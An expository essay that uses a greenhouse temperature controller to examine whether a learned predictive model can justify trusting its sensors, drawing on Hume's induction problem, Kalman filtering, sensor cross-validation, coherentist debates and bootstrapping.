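# Whether a learned predictive model can justify trust in its sensor inputs without necessary laws

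## What is being asked, and why is it hard?

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Any agent that learns from experience depends on it, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether anything justifies it. The dispute matters especially for an agent whose only contact with the world is through sensor readings. Such an agent finds patterns in its readings and uses them to build a predictive model, which assigns probabilities to future readings. When it acts on that model, it relies on the readings to reflect the world and on the patterns to continue. The question is whether the model justifies this reliance. Some philosophers hold that it can only if the patterns result from necessary laws of nature. Others hold that patterns that merely happen to hold are enough, and still others that nothing is enough, not even necessary laws.

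### A controller with three thermometers

Imagine a small computer that will open the roof vents of a greenhouse when the plants get too hot. Three thermometer probes hang from a beam, and each sends the computer a number every ten minutes. The computer starts with no information about sunlight, glass or seasons. From February to July, before anyone connects it to the vents, it only stores the numbers and fits a model to them. By July, the model predicts about 16 °C before dawn and a peak near 31 °C in mid-afternoon, and is seldom wrong by more than half a degree.

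The controller can now do three things that look alike. At ten to ten, it can predict that the second probe's next reading, at ten o'clock, will be 22.5. When that reading arrives, it can treat it as evidence that the air around the plants is at 22.5 °C (trust in an input). Finally, it can do both tomorrow, when it will open the vents at noon because the model predicts a hot afternoon (trust in a prediction) and because it assumes that the probes will still be accurate that afternoon.

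Predicting a reading and trusting it are easy to confuse, since a model that predicted its readings badly would seem to have lost touch with its surroundings. But suppose the builder fixed a small heater to the same beam, a hand's breadth from the probes, and set it to run on a timer. Each reading *r* is then the air temperature *a* plus whatever the heater adds, *h*:

*r* = *a* + *h*

The controller stores only *r*. Suppose that in one greenhouse the heater is off and the air follows a certain daily curve, while in another the air is cooler and the heater warms the probe by exactly the difference. Both greenhouses produce the same readings, so the controller learns the same model, makes the same predictions, and has the same prediction error (the difference between a reading and what the model expected). In the greenhouse with the heater, it opens the vents even though the plants are cold.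 A longer record does not help, because the readings would continue to be identical. Using three probes instead of one does not help either if the heater warms all three equally.

A model can predict inaccurate readings better than accurate ones. Clouds and wind make air temperature vary irregularly, while a heater on a timer follows the same schedule every day. If the heater affects a temperature probe much more than the surrounding air does, the readings become easier to predict but less accurate as measurements of air temperature. Conversely, a working probe beside a door that visitors open at random will produce readings that no model predicts well, even though they may all be accurate.

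The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indications, such as the digits on its display, which describe the instrument's state, from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object being measured. On the model-based accounts the entry describes, inferring an outcome from the digits requires assumptions about the object, the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration, so the same digits can lead to different outcomes under different assumptions. Psychologists face the same difficulty with questionnaires. A statistical model may fit the answers very well and still leave open what the questionnaire measures, so psychologists treat answering that question as a separate task, called validation.

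### Two senses of "justified"

Whether the controller's reliance is justified also depends on what "justified" means. A belief might count as justified because the believer could give a reason for it, or because it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* treats this as a dispute about what justification depends on. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is internal to the thinker, which they often take to mean what the thinker can reach by reflection. Externalists hold that it can depend on other things too.

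In one of the standard test cases, a surgeon puts a tiny, very accurate thermometer in a man's head. Keith Lehrer describes the case in a 1990 passage that *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* reproduces. The thermometer causes the man to have correct thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know it is there, is only slightly puzzled by the thoughts, and never checks them against an ordinary thermometer. One day he accepts that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer concludes that the man does not know this, because he has no idea whether his temperature thoughts are reliable. Laurence BonJour had argued similarly about justification, using the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his power and who comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York.

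Not everyone accepts these verdicts. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer's story leaves out too much and so leads readers into mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation. Amia Srinivasan offers a case that supports the opposite verdict. A dinner guest of Arab descent leaves convinced that her host is racist. She is right, and her belief comes from cues she cannot name. Srinivasan thinks that the guest knows her host is racist and that her belief is justified.

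A controller with sound probes and no heater nearby is in Truetemp's position, because its inputs are reliable but it has no evidence for them except more inputs. The opposite case is just as easy to produce. If the controller is given a calibration certificate for each probe and someone then moves the heater next to the probes, it has a respectable reason to trust unreliable inputs. The question of whether a learned model can *justify* trust is mostly about reasons, but the plants depend on reliability, so an answer has to address both.

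### Regularities and necessary laws

A regularity is a pattern that holds in fact. For example, if the air in a greenhouse warms up on every clear morning, that is a regularity, whether or not it had to happen. A necessary law is stronger because it makes its instances happen, so they could not go otherwise while the law holds. On the Humean view, the laws of nature are regularities, or the best summary of them, and there are no necessary connections in nature. On the necessitarian view, laws are necessary connections or rest on them.

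The controller cannot tell from its record whether sunshine has to warm the air or simply always does, because both worlds would produce the same readings up to any given date. The worlds differ in whether anything makes the pattern hold. Necessitarians hope that they therefore also differ in whether a record of the pattern gives a reason to expect it to continue.

### Hume's argument

The argument that makes this hope attractive comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who gave it in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

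In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume begins by denying that we can infer an effect just by examining its cause. No object, considered by itself, implies the existence of another, since we can always think of the first without the second. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of the *Enquiry*, he writes that even with flawless reason, Adam could not have told from the look of clear, flowing water that he might drown in it. He could learn that only from experience. Experience supplies what Hume calls constant conjunction. For example, we remember flame and that heat has accompanied it every time we have met it.

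From here the argument runs as follows.

1. "Flame has always come with heat" and "the next flame will come with heat" are different propositions, and the one does not contain the other. If reason takes us across, it must use a further premise: that the cases we have not observed resemble those we have. Later writers call this the Uniformity Principle.

2. No one can demonstrate that premise. A demonstration, as Hume uses the word, establishes something whose denial is a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in a change in the course of nature. One can clearly conceive of a thing that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. One can equally conceive that tomorrow the sun comes up and the greenhouse cools.

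3. Experience cannot support the premise either. An argument from experience passes from something seen or remembered to something that is neither. In Hume's view only the relation of cause and effect can carry it there, and we know that relation only through past conjunctions. To extend those conjunctions is already to presume that the unobserved resembles the observed. Anyone who argues for the presumption in this way is, as Hume puts it, "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

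So, Hume concludes, we suppose the resemblance and are never able to prove it.

The third step is the one that people resist, and the controller shows why it is hard to get round. Its log contains some 180 evenings on which it predicted the next day from the days before and came out right. Surely that counts for something? The log does show that days which once lay in the future turned out like the days before them. Whether the days that still lie in the future will do the same is the original question, and to answer it from the log one has to assume that the unlogged days resemble the logged ones. (Whether an argument may ever lend support to the method that it uses is a question about circularity in general, and some philosophers think that it may.)

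The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument in eight premises. The last is that if no chain of reasoning leads from the observed to the unobserved, the inference is not justified. Some scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, doubt that Hume held this premise. They read him as making a claim in cognitive psychology about how the mind makes the inference, without judging whether it should. Whether or not they are right, "justified" in this premise means supported by reasons. Someone who uses the word to mean reliable can accept that there is no such chain of reasoning and still call the inference justified, provided that nature in fact continues as before.

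Hume attributed prediction to custom, a kind of instinct. He thought it served us well and did not recommend that anyone stop. He wrote, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation for predicting. An engineer who has to decide whether to connect the vents may be satisfied in the same way. That satisfaction settles what people will do, but it gives them no reason to offer in defence of doing it.

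Two complaints about the argument are fair. The first is that a demonstration that fails to show that tomorrow *will* resemble today might still show that it *probably* will. Whether existing attempts to do this succeed depends on what a learner may assume before it has any data. The second is that the Uniformity Principle is vague, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. In the controller's record, every month has been warmer than the one before, and if the controller extends that pattern, it will predict a very hot December. The principle alone does not determine which patterns the controller should extend.

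### The probe's accuracy is a generalisation too

Hume's argument about induction applies to an agent's sensors as well as to the events they measure, though people usually present it as being about events and treat the senses as fixed. The claim that a probe reads accurately is a generalisation from past cases, and it covers many readings that nobody has checked.

Suppose the installer compared the second probe with a reference thermometer on forty mornings and found them within 0.3 °C of each other every time. To trust the next reading, he has to assume that the unchecked occasions resemble those forty. He can't prove this, because it involves no contradiction for a probe to start drifting on the forty-first morning, and real probes do drift. If he answers that probes of this make have always lasted ten years, he is citing another past regularity and needs the same kind of assumption to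 extend it.

One might object that trusting a probe doesn't require nature as a whole to be uniform, only that this probe, on this beam, keeps working as it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Norton and Samir Okasha, among others, hold more generally that each inductive inference rests on its own empirical presupposition, which turns Hume's circle into a regress. The belief that the probe will stay steady rests on a claim about solder and damp, that claim rests on another, and so on. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly. Okasha says only that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle, and others think the sceptical conclusion still holds.

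The controller is worse off than the installer, who has a table pairing the probe's past readings with air temperatures and has to work out how to continue it. The controller has never had the air's temperature except as a reading, so it has no past pairings to extend. Hume made the corresponding claim about human beings in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, a later section of the *Enquiry*. He argued that whether external objects produce our perceptions is a question of fact, which experience should settle, but that the mind has only perceptions and never observes their connection with objects, so here experience "is, and must be entirely silent". The installer's position may not be so different, because his air temperatures came from a reference thermometer, which is another instrument, and he read it with his eyes.

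So trusting an input requires more than trusting a prediction of the next reading. Prediction requires a justification for extending a pattern that the controller has observed. Trusting the input also requires a link between the reading and the air, and the controller's evidence fits the greenhouse with the hidden heater and the one without it equally well.

### What necessary laws would have to supply

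Hume argues in the *Treatise* that appealing to causal powers does not justify expecting the next flame to be hot. The appeal is that flame produces heat, so it must have a power to do so, and if that power necessarily brings the effect with it, the next flame will be hot. Hume grants for the sake of argument that past production implies a power, but replies that we never observe the power, only the sensible qualities that went with it. Past experience can show at most that a particular object had the power at a particular moment, which gives no reason to expect the same power the next time those qualities appear. Adding that powers have stayed with their objects so far only raises the same question again. In the greenhouse, even if something in the probe's metal compelled the signal to follow the air on Monday, the controller still receives only a number on Thursday, and relying on that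 number requires assuming that the compulsion is still there.

Defenders of necessary laws now argue from explanation, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Armstrong, BonJour and John Foster. If a coin keeps landing heads, chance becomes harder to believe, and we infer that the coin is biased. Saying that it also lands heads in the unobserved cases would lengthen the run without explaining it. These philosophers argue that any long regularity in nature likewise needs something that brings it about, and that a natural necessity can do this while mere constant conjunction cannot. A necessity that explains past observations would then also govern future events.

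That demand requires something in nature that does more than sum up its instances. The observed pattern must give a reason to believe in it, or Hume's question about powers arises again. It must also hold beyond the observed cases, since a law that lapsed in July would explain the readings up to July just as completely. For an agent like the controller, these requirements apply to both the daily course of the temperature and the link between the air and the probe. The link is harder, because a heater on a timer warms the probes beside it by laws as strict as any that govern the air.

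## How does a learned model decide how far to trust a sensor?

To give one reading more weight than another, a model has to represent the state of the world separately from the sensor's readings. A model that only extrapolated from past readings could not represent a reading as wrong. Engineers make this separation with four parts. The hidden state is the quantity of interest that cannot be observed directly, such as the temperature of the air around the plants. A model of change gives probabilities for the next state given the present one, and a sensor model gives probabilities for each possible reading given the state. An update rule then combines the expected state with the new reading. The weight it gives the reading is a numerical measure of the controller's trust in that input.

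### One step of a filter

The Kalman filter does all this with very little arithmetic. For each hidden quantity, it keeps a best estimate and a variance, which is the model's predicted average squared error. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of an error, so a variance of 4 corresponds to errors of about 2 degrees.

Suppose the controller is in its second week and its model is still rough. At 9:50 it estimates the air temperature at 18 °C, with a variance of 0.8. Its model of change adds 2 degrees for a sunny morning and 3.2 to the variance, because clouds and wind make the rise uncertain. So it expects 20 °C at 10:00, with a variance of 4. Its model of the sensor gives the probe's errors a variance of 1. The probe then reads 23 °C.

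gain = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The gain is the share of the prediction error that the controller treats as information about the air. Here the probe is more precise than the prediction, so the estimate moves most of the way to the reading. If the probe's errors had a variance of 36, the gain would be 0.1 and the same reading would move the estimate only to 20.3.

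How far the controller should trust the probe therefore depends on the two variances. If the manufacturer hasn't supplied them, the controller can learn them from the readings by assuming that the air's changes last and the probe's errors don't. If a random error makes the ten o'clock reading too high, the change from the previous reading will be too large and the change to the next one too small, whereas real warming raises the later readings too. So the controller takes the change between each pair of successive readings and subtracts the change it expected. The remainders have variance *Q* + 2*R*, where *Q* is the variance of the air's unexpected changes and *R* is the variance of the probe's errors. Neighbouring remainders have a covariance of −*R*, so a high one tends to come next to a low one. A record with a variance of 5.2 and a covariance of −1 gives *R* = 1 and *Q* = 3.2, the figures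 in the example.

Within limits, this method can learn how good a sensor is without ever seeing the true values. It separates sensor errors from real changes by assuming that errors are brief. If a heater pushes the readings up for three hours, the method therefore treats the rise as a change in the air. The probe's variance stays at 1, and the controller keeps accepting 80 per cent of whatever the heater adds.

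### Testing the prediction errors

The new variance in the example doesn't depend on the reading. If the probe had sent 30 instead of 23, the estimate would have jumped to 28 and the variance would still have been 0.8, so the controller would have treated a much stranger result as equally certain. Engineers therefore add a test.

The model implies how large its prediction errors should be. The expectation has a variance of 4 and the probe adds 1, so the errors should have a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.24. A reading of 23 lies 1.3 standard deviations from the expected 20, which is ordinary. A reading of 30 lies about 4.5 standard deviations out. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, an error that large occurs less than once in 100,000 readings, so the controller has a good reason to set the reading aside. A stricter limit catches more faults but also rejects more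 good data. With a limit of three standard deviations, a healthy probe that sends 144 readings a day will fail the test by chance about once every two and a half days.

Skipping a reading doesn't settle whether the probe was wrong. Each time the controller skips one, its uncertainty about the air grows by another 3.2. If the readings stay ten degrees above what it expects, the next lies 3.5 standard deviations out and the one after that just under 3, so a controller with its limit at 3 accepts it. That is sensible if somebody has lit a stove in the greenhouse, but the controller would also accept the reading if a fault in the probe were adding ten degrees. This test alone can't distinguish the two cases.

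The test also compares readings only with the model's predictions. It detects a heater on the day someone installs it, but once the model has learned the heater's schedule, the prediction errors are too small for the test to detect it.

### Bridge hypotheses

In the worked example, the controller modeled the sensor's reading as the air temperature plus a random error. That model is a hypothesis like any other, and the controller could have used a different one that also added the heater's contribution. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an essay on how an artificial reasoner could learn about a world that contains it, uses the term "bridge hypotheses" for hypotheses that link what a model posits to what the agent receives.

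Its example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives a sequence of colours (cyan, magenta and yellow). Cai assumes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. The tiles are white, black or grey and change by fixed laws, and the colours come in fours because Cai has four neighbours. Under Hypothesis A, black always appears as cyan, white as yellow and grey as magenta, and the tiles change by two rules that each have an exception. Hypothesis B has only one rule, that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but adds that a grey tile to the north appears as if it were black. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has received so far, but they differ on what the grid now contains and which colours will come next.

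The controller can therefore attribute an oddity in the data either to the world or to the sensor. Suppose the greenhouse readings rise by three degrees at two o'clock every morning and fall again at four. Perhaps the air really does warm up then, for some reason unrelated to the sun. Or perhaps the air cools steadily all night and something warms the probes. The controller can fit the first explanation by keeping its bridge simple and complicating its model of the weather, or fit the second by doing the reverse.

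According to the essay, neither a simple world nor simple bridges should always take priority. An agent with unlimited freedom to complicate its bridges could claim that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each atom to some complex experience. An agent that insists on the simplest bridges will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its own mental states. The essay also advises against building in one fixed bridge, because the designers are not certain how the agent's inputs arise and its hardware may change. It recommends that the agent assign probabilities to several bridges and update them.

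This is good advice, but updating works only where the bridges lead to different readings. Cai's hypotheses do, so Cai can wait for more colours. The greenhouse with the hidden heater and the one without it lead to the same readings, so any preference between them can only come from the controller's prior, the probabilities it assigned to hypotheses before receiving any data.

### Checking sensors against a model of the world

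Self-driving cars have the same problem with much richer inputs. Their perception software usually works upwards from the sensors. A neural network lists the objects in a camera image, and further software combines such lists into a model of the road. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, object that this infers causes from effects, even though many different scenes can cause the same image. They propose that the car instead use its model of the road to predict what each sensor's software should report, such as where the lane markings will appear in the next frame. The sensor would then return only the difference from that prediction. They compare this to a Kalman filter extended from numbers to things like an object's type and intentions.

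Small prediction errors lead to small corrections. Large ones count as a surprise, and the car can respond by adjusting the sensors, the model or the world. The pattern of errors helps it choose. If one sensor or one group of similar sensors disagrees with the model, a temporary glitch is likely and the car can ignore those sensors for a while. If many sensors disagree with the model, the model is probably wrong. Adjusting the world covers cases like a camera dazzled by the sun, where the car can change lanes to drive in the shadow of a truck.

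Background knowledge can also help. In one of their examples, a camera's software has been tracking a van and suddenly reports a bicycle, because the van has a picture of a bicycle on its back doors. If the car has data showing that the law bans bicycles from this road, it can keep the van in its model and discount the report.

A system can fail by giving too little weight to its accumulated model, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. According to Jha and colleagues, radar first classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then switched between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never determined where she was going, even though the sensors had detected her for several seconds.

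Jha and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their proposal. If a perception system cannot detect red cars, the model contains none and predicts none, and the sensor readings match the prediction. Prediction errors therefore stay small until the collision. Jha and colleagues call such faults systemic and want developers to remove them beforehand by testing in simulation, where someone can compare the car's model with the simulated scene. This remedy is reasonable, but it works because the tester has access to the true scene, which a car on the road never has. Their paper is also purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study, so it gives no estimate of how often surprising readings would reveal faults in practice.

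### Learning a sensor's noise from disagreement

The greenhouse's three probes give the controller another way to measure each one's noise. If the probes hang in the same air, each reading is the air temperature plus that probe's own error. Subtracting one reading from another removes the air temperature and leaves the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of that difference is the sum of the two probes' error variances.

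Suppose the controller finds a variance of 5 for the difference between probes 1 and 2, 10 for probes 1 and 3, and 13 for probes 2 and 3. Adding the two figures that involve probe 1 counts its variance twice and each of the others once. Subtracting the third figure removes the other two probes' variances, leaving twice probe 1's variance.

probe 1: (5 + 10 − 13) ÷ 2 = 1

probe 2: (5 + 13 − 10) ÷ 2 = 4

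probe 3: (10 + 13 − 5) ÷ 2 = 9

The controller uses no reference thermometer. It can then weight the probes by their precision, at about 73, 18 and 8 per cent, and it calculates that the weighted average has a variance of only 0.73.

However, the subtraction removes any error that all three probes share, just as it removes the air temperature. If a heater raises every probe's reading by five degrees, the figures 5, 10 and 13 stay the same.

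An error that only two probes share is worse, because it misleads the controller about which probe to trust. Suppose draughts from a door give probes 1 and 2 a shared error with a variance of 6. Their separate errors have variances of 1 and 4, and probe 3, away from the door, has errors with a variance of 3. The differences between pairs of probes again have variances of 5, 10 and 13, so the controller draws the same conclusions as before. But the true variances are now 7, 10 and 3, so it gives the least weight to the best probe. Its weighted average has a variance of about 5.8, nearly twice that of probe 3 alone.

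So a great deal depends on independence, and the differences themselves can't establish it. Engineers try to achieve it by using different kinds of sensors. Jha and colleagues see no reason to suppose that several interpretations of the same image fail independently, but find it plausible that sensors using different physical phenomena do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, say there is little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but that it is difficult to demonstrate the benefit in a particular case and estimate its size.

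### What agreement proves

Most people would take agreement between two probes as a sign that both are working, and a small calculation shows how strong that sign is.

Let each probe report one of ten temperature bands. Each is reliable with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and a reliable probe always reports the true band. An unreliable one picks a band at random. There are three ways for them to agree:

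- Both are reliable (probability 0.25). They are certain to agree, which contributes 0.25.
- Exactly one is reliable (probability 0.5). They agree one time in ten, which contributes 0.05.
- Neither is reliable (probability 0.25). They again agree one time in ten, which contributes 0.025.

The total probability of agreement is 0.325, and 0.25 of that comes from the case where both probes are reliable. Agreement therefore raises the probability that both are reliable from 0.25 to 0.25 ÷ 0.325, or about 0.77. The band they agree on is correct with a probability of about 0.93. Agreement is strong evidence largely because there are many bands, so random probes seldom coincide. With only two bands, agreement would raise the probability that both are reliable to just 0.40.

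A common-cause fault makes both probes wrong in the same way at the same time. For example, a software error might feed both channels the same false number. We can add such a fault to the example with a prior probability of 0.05, so that it guarantees agreement and everything else stays as it was in the remaining 0.95. Agreement then raises the probability of the fault from 0.05 to 0.14 and the probability that both probes are reliable to 0.66. But the odds in favour of both probes being reliable, rather than sharing this fault, stay at 4.75 to 1.

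Agreement between the probes is certain whether they are working or have the fault. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other, is therefore 1. Further agreement can only rule out the hypothesis that the probes are random. After three agreements in a row, the probability of the fault is about 17 per cent, and it stays there even if the probes go on agreeing for a year.

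Philosophers have argued about the same question in terms of witnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence on its own, but witnesses who were not telling the truth would be very unlikely to agree, because each could have told any of a large number of stories. Lewis compared such agreement to drawing the one white marble from a large number of marbles several times in a row. But he insisted that no amount of agreement could make the reports credible unless each had some credibility to begin with.

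BonJour disagreed in 1985. He thought Lewis's example showed that the witnesses need no initial credibility as long as they are independent, because truth-telling eventually becomes the only available explanation of their agreement. If he was right, an agent that knows nothing about its sensors could start with no trust in them and gain it from their agreement.

Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997 that agreement among independent reports can't create credibility if no report has any on its own, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002. The proof is short in terms of likelihood ratios. If a single report doesn't change the probability of a claim, the report must be just as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, so its ratio is 1. If the reports are independent once we fix whether the claim is true, their ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is still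 1 however many reports there are. Ten reports with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 1,024, because each already has some credibility.

The proof does depend on how one defines its terms. Olsson himself noted in 2005 that Lewis had used a weaker notion of independence, and that on this weaker notion individually worthless reports can support a claim together. Huemer later rejected the standard definitions and showed that, on definitions he prefers, BonJour's position is at least consistent. He didn't show that agreement between worthless reports must produce support. Ted Poston goes further and argues that the result is an artefact of putting the question in terms of probability. But the standard notion of independence has proved very useful elsewhere, and a controller that calculates with probabilities can hardly dismiss them here. Its 0.77 came partly from the 0.5 that it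 gave each probe at the start. (Whether it could earn that 0.5 from the probes' own record is the problem of bootstrapping, and philosophers dispute that too.)

One might still expect that two agreeing instruments always support a hypothesis better than one instrument used twice. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show that this is false. They also assume that an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser. Let *r* be the probability that it is reliable, and *a* the probability that a randomiser gives a positive report. A second positive report on the same prediction always helps the hypothesis, whichever instrument it comes from. But two instruments help more than one only if

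1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0

Two positive reports from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than one positive report from each of two instruments. For example, suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.5 and makes its prediction 90 per cent probable, where the prediction would otherwise be 10 per cent probable. If the probability that an instrument is reliable (*r*) and the probability that a randomiser gives a positive report (*a*) are both 0.2, two reports from one instrument raise the hypothesis to 0.80, while one from each of two instruments raises it only to 0.77. A randomiser with *a* = 0.2 seldom gives a positive report, so an instrument that gives two is probably not a randomiser, which makes both reports more credible. But if a doubtful instrument gives positive reports on two different predictions, the hypothesis can lose probability, because the instrument is now more likely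 to be one that gives positive reports regardless of the truth.

These results depend on how an unreliable instrument behaves. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, finds that varied sources regain their advantage if unreliable ones are systematically biased instead of random. But when he allows for degrees of independence, varied sources no longer always have it. Claveau and Grenier report that the advantage fails in his model only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both models because their unreliable instruments deliver completely irrelevant information. That criticism seems right for the greenhouse. A probe beside a heater reads too high, but its readings are still informative because they rise and fall with the air temperature.

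### Calibration and active testing

Calibration tests a sensor against cases where the answer is known, which provides evidence beyond more agreement. Nagarjuna (2026), in *From Truth to Trust*, observes that a mercury thermometer is possible only because the height of the column depends on the temperature, and that calibration checks that this dependence holds within tolerances. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, an archaeologist can test a doubtful technique for dating artefacts on objects that carry a date chiselled by a reliable stonemason. If the technique dates those objects correctly, it deserves more trust on other artefacts.

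Often a sensor can't be checked against a known case, only against another doubtful instrument, and then a match can lower confidence in both. Suppose a probe that reports only "frost" or "no frost" has a 25 per cent chance of being reliable, and the installer compares it with a spare that has a 30 per cent chance. An unreliable probe says "frost" half the time, whatever the weather. On a night when the probability of frost is only 10 per cent, both say "frost". The chance of this pair of reports is 0.065 if the first probe is reliable and 0.19 if it isn't, so the match lowers the probability that the probe is reliable from 25 per cent to about 10 per cent. Bovens and Hartmann prove the general result that matching reports reduce confidence when the matched claims are improbable enough and the calibrating instrument is doubtful enough.

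So far the controller has only received readings. Suppose the builder adds a motor that can move the second probe and a small element that can heat it. The controller can then test hypotheses that used to predict the same readings by creating situations where they predict different ones. Heating the second probe should make the two readings differ by a predictable amount if both probes work, but they will still match if a software fault is copying one number into both channels. After one minute of heating, the likelihood ratio between these hypotheses becomes very large, though it had stayed at 1 through a year of matching readings.

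Different faults need different tests, as the following table shows for three faults that leave all the probes in agreement.

| Fault | Heat the second probe | Move the second probe off the beam | Put the second probe in melting ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software copies the first probe's reading into every channel | Exposes the fault | Exposes it if the new spot is warmer or cooler | Exposes the fault |
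| A heater warms the beam | Does not expose it | Exposes the fault | Does not expose it |
| All three probes read 3 degrees high | Does not expose it | Does not expose it | Exposes the fault |

A probe beside a hidden heater passes the ice test because the probe works and the problem is its location. The ice test also requires knowing that ice melts at 0 °C, which the controller couldn't have learned from three probes that had always read 3 degrees high.

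The timing of an intervention also matters. If the controller switches the heating element on and off at fixed times, another timer could happen to follow the same schedule. If it instead turns the element on or off at random in each of twenty intervals, an unrelated process that is equally likely to be on or off in each interval has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the whole sequence. The controller's record of its own commands therefore provides evidence that a passive log of readings lacks.

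In *How to Be Sure*, the philosopher Mohan Matthen makes a similar case for human perception. He describes Liz, who thinks the object in her hand is orange but wants to be certain before she bets on it. She takes it into good light, turns it over, moves it away from a coloured background and rests her eyes. Each action removes a possible source of error. Eventually, further looking can neither add to nor contradict her opinion, and Matthen thinks she is then entitled to be sure.

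He argues that a perceiver's own agency supplies part of the evidence. An immobilised patient with no bodily sensation who is wheeled around an object might receive the same views he would have chosen, but he wouldn't know how they relate to one another and couldn't go back to check a suspicious one. A controller without motors is in much the same position, however many probes it has.

In this way, Liz can rule out what Matthen calls empirical doubt, which rests on conditions at a particular place and time and gives no equal reason to doubt other things. If a green background might be distorting the colour of one object, that is no reason to doubt the colour of another object without such a background. A sceptical doubt, by contrast, applies equally to every claim of the same logical type. If Liz might be dreaming, she has equal reason to doubt everything she sees, and she cannot settle the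 doubt by turning objects over.

The heater on the beam raises an empirical doubt about these probes in this spot, and the controller can remove it by moving one of them. A sceptical doubt is that a simulator generates all the controller's readings and adjusts them to fit every command the controller sends. Heating or moving a probe would then produce the same readings as in a real greenhouse, so the likelihood ratio is 1 again, this time for every test the controller could perform. Matthen sets sceptical doubt aside and doesn't claim to answer it.

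He also limits what exploration can establish, even when no one is raising sceptical doubts. Liz can become certain by tasting, smelling and looking that a drink is just like orange juice in taste, smell and appearance, but not that it came from oranges, because someone could have invented a perfect substitute. Air temperature seems more like the juice's origin than its taste. With enough moving and heating, the controller can establish how its probes respond under every condition it can produce. It still needs a bridge hypothesis to infer the air temperature from those responses, and its tests will have ruled out only the rival hypotheses that predicted different responses.

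## Can a model use its own inputs and methods to show that they are reliable?

The greenhouse controller has a log of about 26,000 readings from each probe, and its builder might hope to show from this log alone that the probes are accurate. In 1986, the American philosopher William Alston examined whether the human senses could be shown to be reliable in this way. Suppose a woman wants to show that her senses are reliable, so she keeps a record of how things look to her and how they actually are. On Monday, it looked to her as if there was a cup on the table, and there was. After a few thousand entries without a miss, she concludes that her senses are reliable. But she also used her senses to fill in the second half of each entry, since she knew there was a cup because she could see it.

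Alston called this epistemic circularity. Her premises are only about cups and rain, so the argument doesn't beg the question in the usual way, but she couldn't accept them without already relying on her senses. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable. He also recognized that it does little to help anyone in doubt, because a believer in crystal balls can compile an equally perfect record by checking the ball against itself.

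### The petrol gauge

Jonathan Vogel gave the problem its best-known form in 2000. In his example, a driver called Roxanne trusts her car's petrol gauge, which is reliable, although she doesn't know this. When she sees that the gauge reads full, she believes that the tank is full, and she infers that the gauge was right this time. She does this for months without checking the tank, then concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable. Inferring that a source is reliable from a track record supplied by that same source is called bootstrapping.

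Vogel used the case to argue against reliabilism, the externalist theory that reliable processes produce justified beliefs. Roxanne seems to do nothing wrong on that theory, because the gauge is reliable, her eyesight is good, and she generalises from a large sample. Yet almost nobody thinks she has learned anything about the gauge.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which someone can gain knowledge from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. In one of his examples, a father tells his son that a table in a shop is red, and the son asks whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father answers, without checking the lights, that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights.

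Roxanne's mistake is to count matches that would occur whether or not her gauge was accurate. Suppose the gauge has a 0.6 probability of being accurate and a 0.4 probability of pointing at random to one of ten levels, all equally likely beforehand to be the true level. If she compares the gauge with a dipstick, an accurate gauge is certain to match and a random one matches one time in ten. Each match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10, and three matches raise the probability that the gauge is accurate above 0.999. But if she compares the gauge with a belief she took from it, a random gauge is as certain to match as an accurate one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability is still 0.6 after a thousand matches.

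A more careful Roxanne wouldn't record a match, because when the gauge reads full, the probability that the tank is full is only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. In a hundred readings, she should expect 64 to be correct, which she could have calculated before taking any of them. Bootstrapping seems to work only because she rounds 0.64 up to certainty each time and then counts the rounded figures as data.

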